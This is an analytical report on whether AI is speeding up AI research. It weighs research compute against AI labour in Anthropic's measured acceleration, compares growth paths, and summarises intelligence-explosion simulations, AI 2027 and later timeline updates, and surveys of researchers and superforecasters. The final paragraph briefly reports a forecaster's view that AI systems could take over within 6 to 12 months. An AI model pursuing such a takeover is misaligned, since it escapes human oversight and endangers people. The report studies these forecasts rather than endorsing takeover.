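Karthik Tadepalli questions how much of the speed-up AI can take credit for. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from Greenblatt's formula for software progress, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. With a constant price for extra computing power, the best response is to multiply research compute by K as well:

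K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour then supplies 55 per cent of the gain and chips 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI, 36 per cent to research compute and the remaining 20 per cent to other causes, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument.

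METR's confident statement about compute does not contradict this, because it was about the chips used to train models, not those used for experiments. The interviews also fit, with one researcher saying that the only bottlenecks now were ideas and compute, no longer code. METR's finding of no bottleneck in experiment compute could just mean that Anthropic was able to keep adding chips.

The main weakness is the assumption that compute has a constant price. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers, and both get more expensive as it needs more. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the combined gain reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic moved chips so slowly that it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds such slowness hard to believe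 of a company that thinks constantly about how to divide its chips.

Still, this is a calculation of what Anthropic should have done. Anthropic has not published how much its research compute grew, or whether that growth sped up in late 2025. If compute kept growing at the same rate as before, it could not explain a change in the pace of progress.

How to count the extra chips also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought them only because AI had given its researchers so many ideas to test, it is reasonable to credit AI with both the uplift and the chips, since Anthropic would have had neither without it. But the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds computing power fixed, so only AI's direct contribution counts toward it, and a company that runs short of chips would lose the contribution that came from adding more.

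The argument also lowers Cotra's estimate of the uplift researchers need to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. They need an uplift of about 6 if the supply of experiment chips stays the same, but only 2.5 if the chips increase in step with the uplift, without allowing for rising difficulty. Kwa's best guess for the effect of coding agents in July is also 2.5.

### An earlier jump without coding agents

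The Epoch Capabilities Index had already changed slope in mid-to-late 2024, when the best models began to improve about twice as fast. Coding agents were then too weak to help much. The usual explanation is that reasoning models arrived at around the same time.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of comments by the blogger nostalgebraist, argues in response to METR's assessment that the 2024 jump came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models then led for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic's jump may therefore be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later.

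A forum commenter, Popst, argues that the rise in the ECI came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers any real help. Companies may instead be scaling up expensive new training methods from a very low starting point, which produces fast gains for a time. If a company uses 1 per cent of its training compute on a method, it can increase that share tenfold and still have 90 per cent left for everything else. Once the method takes up half of the compute, doubling its share would leave nothing for other training.

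METR's finding about training compute counts against the simplest form of this explanation, because METR had figures for both reinforcement learning and pretraining. A better recipe for reinforcement learning could still have caused the jump without using more chips, which would fit METR's view that causes other than AI mattered most in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about what has kept the pace high since then. OpenAI's rate stayed high after its 2024 jump, so a new method can evidently support faster progress for more than a few months.

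Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would help to show whether coding agents caused Anthropic's jump. OpenAI's researchers have also had capable agents since late 2025, so if agents were the cause, OpenAI's models should show a jump too. The public index does not clearly show one, but it leaves out unreleased models, and the evidence for Anthropic's jump depended on those.

Combining data from several companies can also make growth appear to accelerate when no individual company is growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. For example, if one company's revenue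 starts at 9 and triples every year, while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

### One jump or a compounding rise

A single change of slope is consistent with several futures. The table shows three hypothetical paths for a company that used to gain 15 points a year on AECI and gained 30 in the year after October 2025. On one path the extra speed disappears after that year, on another it continues, and on the third each half-year's gain is 40 per cent larger than the one before.

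| Months after October 2025 | Total gain if the speed-up fades | If it lasts but does not grow | If it compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 18 | 37.5 | 45 | 54.5 |
| 24 | 45 | 60 | 89 |

All three paths meet at 12 months, about where METR's data end. The difference at six months is only 2.5 points, too small to detect with so few models. Epoch AI scored the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. That 8.8-point range is wider than the 5.8-point gain of the best non-reasoning models between June 2024 (130.0) and February 2025 (135.8).

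On the middle path, progress stays faster than it was before the jump. Each doubling of compute adds an estimated 4.5 ECI points. If AECI points represent about the same gain, 15 points a year is a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, and 30 points is a hundredfold increase. Since ideas get harder to find, a lasting jump may mean that a feedback loop is only just strong enough to sustain the new pace.

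To tell such paths apart on its own index, Epoch AI fits the scores with a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, lines that bend at particular dates, and several smooth curves that keep getting steeper, including a quadratic and an exponential. It chooses between a straight and a bent line with a statistic that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. One bend followed by a straight line would indicate a single jump. A series of upward bends would look much like a smooth accelerating curve, and the distinction would hardly matter.

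With these invented numbers, the lasting and compounding paths are 9.5 points apart by April 2027 and 29 points apart by October 2027. Several models released over that period should be enough to show which path progress is following, if the benchmarks still include tasks the models fail. Until then, it is useful to check whether each gain of a fixed number of points takes less time than the last.

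Faster spending could produce even a clear upward curve. To attribute the curve to AI, outsiders would need monthly figures for Anthropic's research staff and compute, including the chips that run Claude as a researcher. They would also need to know how much each new model adds to research output for a given number of people and chips. If progress kept accelerating while research compute grew at a steady rate, it would be hard to explain without a strengthening feedback loop. If the pace rose and fell with the supply of chips for experiments, Tadepalli's explanation would be more plausible. The data would have to include unreleased models, dated from when staff first used them, because a model can help to build its successor months before the public hears of it.

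## Forecasts by simulation and by experts

Nobody has yet seen how fast AI progresses when AI does all the research, so any estimate of that speed is a forecast. Some forecasters run a growth model many times with different inputs. Others ask AI researchers or people with a good forecasting record.

### A simulation of the first year after full automation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate a company that has just automated its AI research and gets no more chips. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. Software progress speeds up much less, because experiments still need chips and parallel work overlaps. A simple growth model gives a 15-fold speed-up, while a survey of five researchers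 implies 10-fold or 28-fold, depending on the wording of the question. Davidson and Houlden use a lower central estimate of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

After this jump, the time for each doubling of software quality depends on the time for the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

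Here p measures how much extra labour speeds up progress at any one moment, and its middle value is 0.3. The return to research, r, accounts for the share of research that depends on experiments, so its middle value of 1.2 would be 2.4 if written as λ/β. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The value of 1.2 comes from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, which rough adjustments raised to 4 and then lowered to 1.2. The simulations use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6.

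The model also includes a limit on how much software can improve, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of this limit from the human brain, which uses about 10^24 operations to learn over 30 years. If the first AI system able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They allow for a gap of anywhere from 100 to a million times.

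Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. A brain receives very little data for its size, and a specialist spends only part of each day on relevant study. Brain cells adjust their connections using only local signals, while software can adjust a whole network at once. They guess that removing such limits would give a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10.

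Together, the two steps leave room for software to become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so gains of this size would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace. In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden admit that estimating the ceiling involves a lot of guesswork, and that gains this large would far exceed anything on record.

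With these inputs, the simulations give a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of progress happen within one year, and an 18 per cent chance that at least ten years do. The chances of the same amounts happening within four months are 41 and 12 per cent. A "year of progress" here includes the gains that usually come from extra chips. Software has supplied about half of the total, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software gains at the usual rate.

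The table uses their formula with the middle values for p and the initial speed-up. It gives the years of progress made in the first 12 months.

| r at the start | Ceiling 6 years away | Ceiling 11 years away | Ceiling 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 2.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| 3.6 | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The ceiling makes no difference when r is 0.4, because progress slows long before reaching it. When r is 3.6, software reaches the ceiling or comes very close within the year, so the result depends on the ceiling assumed. The initial speed-up also has a large effect. With r at 1.2 and the ceiling 11 years away, a twofold speed-up gives 1.1 years of progress and a 32-fold speed-up gives 6.7.

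Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI takes over research gradually over five years. Because this takeover starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain, they raised the middle value of r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling to 14 years away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models barely changed the results. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the probabilities are best read as a summary of their assumptions.

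*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler projection, in which progress becomes ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. The projection leaves out limits on compute and data, and it uses a λ of 1.4, although duplicated work should keep λ below 1. With a λ of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

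### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up. In their typical case, each doubling of AI's contribution took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 per cent chance of a faster intelligence explosion than this, by their own rough comparison.

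The group replaced the model that December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) centres on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It tests whether better taste alone, without extra chips or better coding, would make each doubling shorter than the last. With middle values for the inputs, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of runs, and in 17 per cent they shorten at least as fast as in the old model. The main reason for the change is a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how long AI took to go from ordinary to expert human level on other skills.

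The new model also moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming less help from AI before that point. The old model had left out the rising difficulty of research, and a bug had exaggerated the effect of intermediate systems. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for experiment compute, and new estimates of other inputs added about a year each. AI Futures Project says these corrections changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

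New evidence moved forecasts earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", which a company would value more than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added retraining time, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. It also began to extrapolate from uplift, assuming that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

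Kokotajlo estimated current coding uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, where 1 means no uplift. He estimated that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. Growing that gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The forecast depends on these uplift estimates. If current uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date moves to the autumn of 2027.

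The latest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their revision also depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

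### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The team had invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviewees may not be typical of the field.

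The interviews don't show exactly how many participants expect an explosion. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. These numbers are harder to interpret because the definition given to participants described an explosion as "exponential growth" that eventually needs no people. By some measures, AI capability already grows exponentially, with no increase in the growth rate.

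Most participants expected AI to master coding first and then move on to research. The more confident ones saw few obstacles after that. A professor described much of AI research as an enormous search through design choices and settings, which AI could carry out with enough computing power. A researcher at an AI company thought the key threshold was a model's ability to judge its own answers, after which human time would no longer hold back progress.

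Doubters mentioned compute in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with research ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that even experts can't recognise a field-changing idea in advance, and that models learn what is typical, whereas the valuable ideas are exceptions. A participant at an AI company objected to the idea that self-improvement would be a sudden event, because AI already contributes to AI research and its contribution is growing gradually.

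Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and had seen models before the public did. But they also work for firms that depend on investors, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such firms. Agreement among several of them therefore counts for less than agreement among the same number of independent experts. Academics face pressure in the other direction. One participant said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

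### Panels of experts and superforecasters

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. The study defined this as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8 per cent among ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

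The study then asked both groups how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that level. The experts put the acceleration above 50 per cent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

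Replacing one or two of the 18 participants could have changed either median, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The superforecasters had no stake in AI companies but also no access to unreleased models. The study came out in August 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

### Jack Clark's forecast

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a personal forecast, based on public evidence, of when a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) puts the chance at about 60 per cent by the end of 2028, and 30 per cent by the end of 2027. These numbers imply a 43 per cent chance that it will happen in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

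Clark points to rapid gains on many tests of research skills. On one test, in which AI must reproduce the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 22 to 96 per cent in 15 months. AI did less well at fine-tuning small models, where the best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent and versions made by human experts scored 51. Clark concludes that AI can automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering, but is less sure about research that needs original ideas. This doubt is why Clark gives a lower figure for 2027. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has since weakened it, at least for mathematics.

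The forecast is about automation, and a model that trained its successor unaided could still do so slowly. Clark expects an uncreative system to advance more slowly than a creative one. He writes that if automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods, but a shortage of chips or a company's decision to keep people in charge could also delay it. Clark knows much more than outsiders about one leading company, but his employer benefits if investors share his expectations.

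### The 2025 forecasts and the 2026 measurements

These forecasts are easy to confuse because they describe different events.

| Source | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | Three years of progress in one, once AI does all the research | 57% |
| METR's pilot, experts | August 2025 | Threefold acceleration over two years, before 2029 | 20% |
| METR's pilot, superforecasters | August 2025 | The same | 8% |
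| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor unaided, by the end of 2028 | About 60% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace all human researchers | Probably in 2027 |

The first two rows need not conflict, because the simulation assumes full automation, while the experts also had to consider whether it would happen in time. Someone who gave full automation a 35 per cent chance of arriving early enough, and accepted the simulation's 57 per cent, would estimate an overall probability of 20 per cent.

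No company has fully automated its research, so the main simulation remains untested, but the gradual version can be compared with METR's estimate for Anthropic. If progress doubled, AI caused 80 per cent of the increase and software previously supplied half of all progress, then AI made software progress about 2.6 times as fast. In the gradual version, with a middle value of eight for the final speed-up, AI's effect starts at 10 per cent and reaches roughly the same 2.6-fold speed-up after one year. The match depends on using October 2025 as the start date. If AI's contribution began to build a year earlier, the model would predict a factor of about 4.

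The *AI 2027* scenario seems to have predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 per cent. The August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR was right. The earlier grades averaged many measures, while the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up research, which in August was one of the measures furthest behind.

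The doubling METR reports is still short of the threefold acceleration in its pilot study. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute rose a million-fold, or about 20 doublings, in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At an estimated 4.5 index points per doubling, a company would have to gain about 90 points in two years to match that rise. Anthropic's yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to a chart from METR's report reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Two years at the new pace would give 58 points, so if the company gained 29 in the first year, it would need 61 in the second. The two-year period can start as late as January 2027, so it remains open whether a company will reach 90 points. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks at one company, whereas the pilot asked forecasters to imagine experts judging the economic value of models.

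The superforecasters would probably give more than 8 per cent today, since many other people have changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. Many of these forecasts changed after the same METR report, so they add little independent support for its findings.
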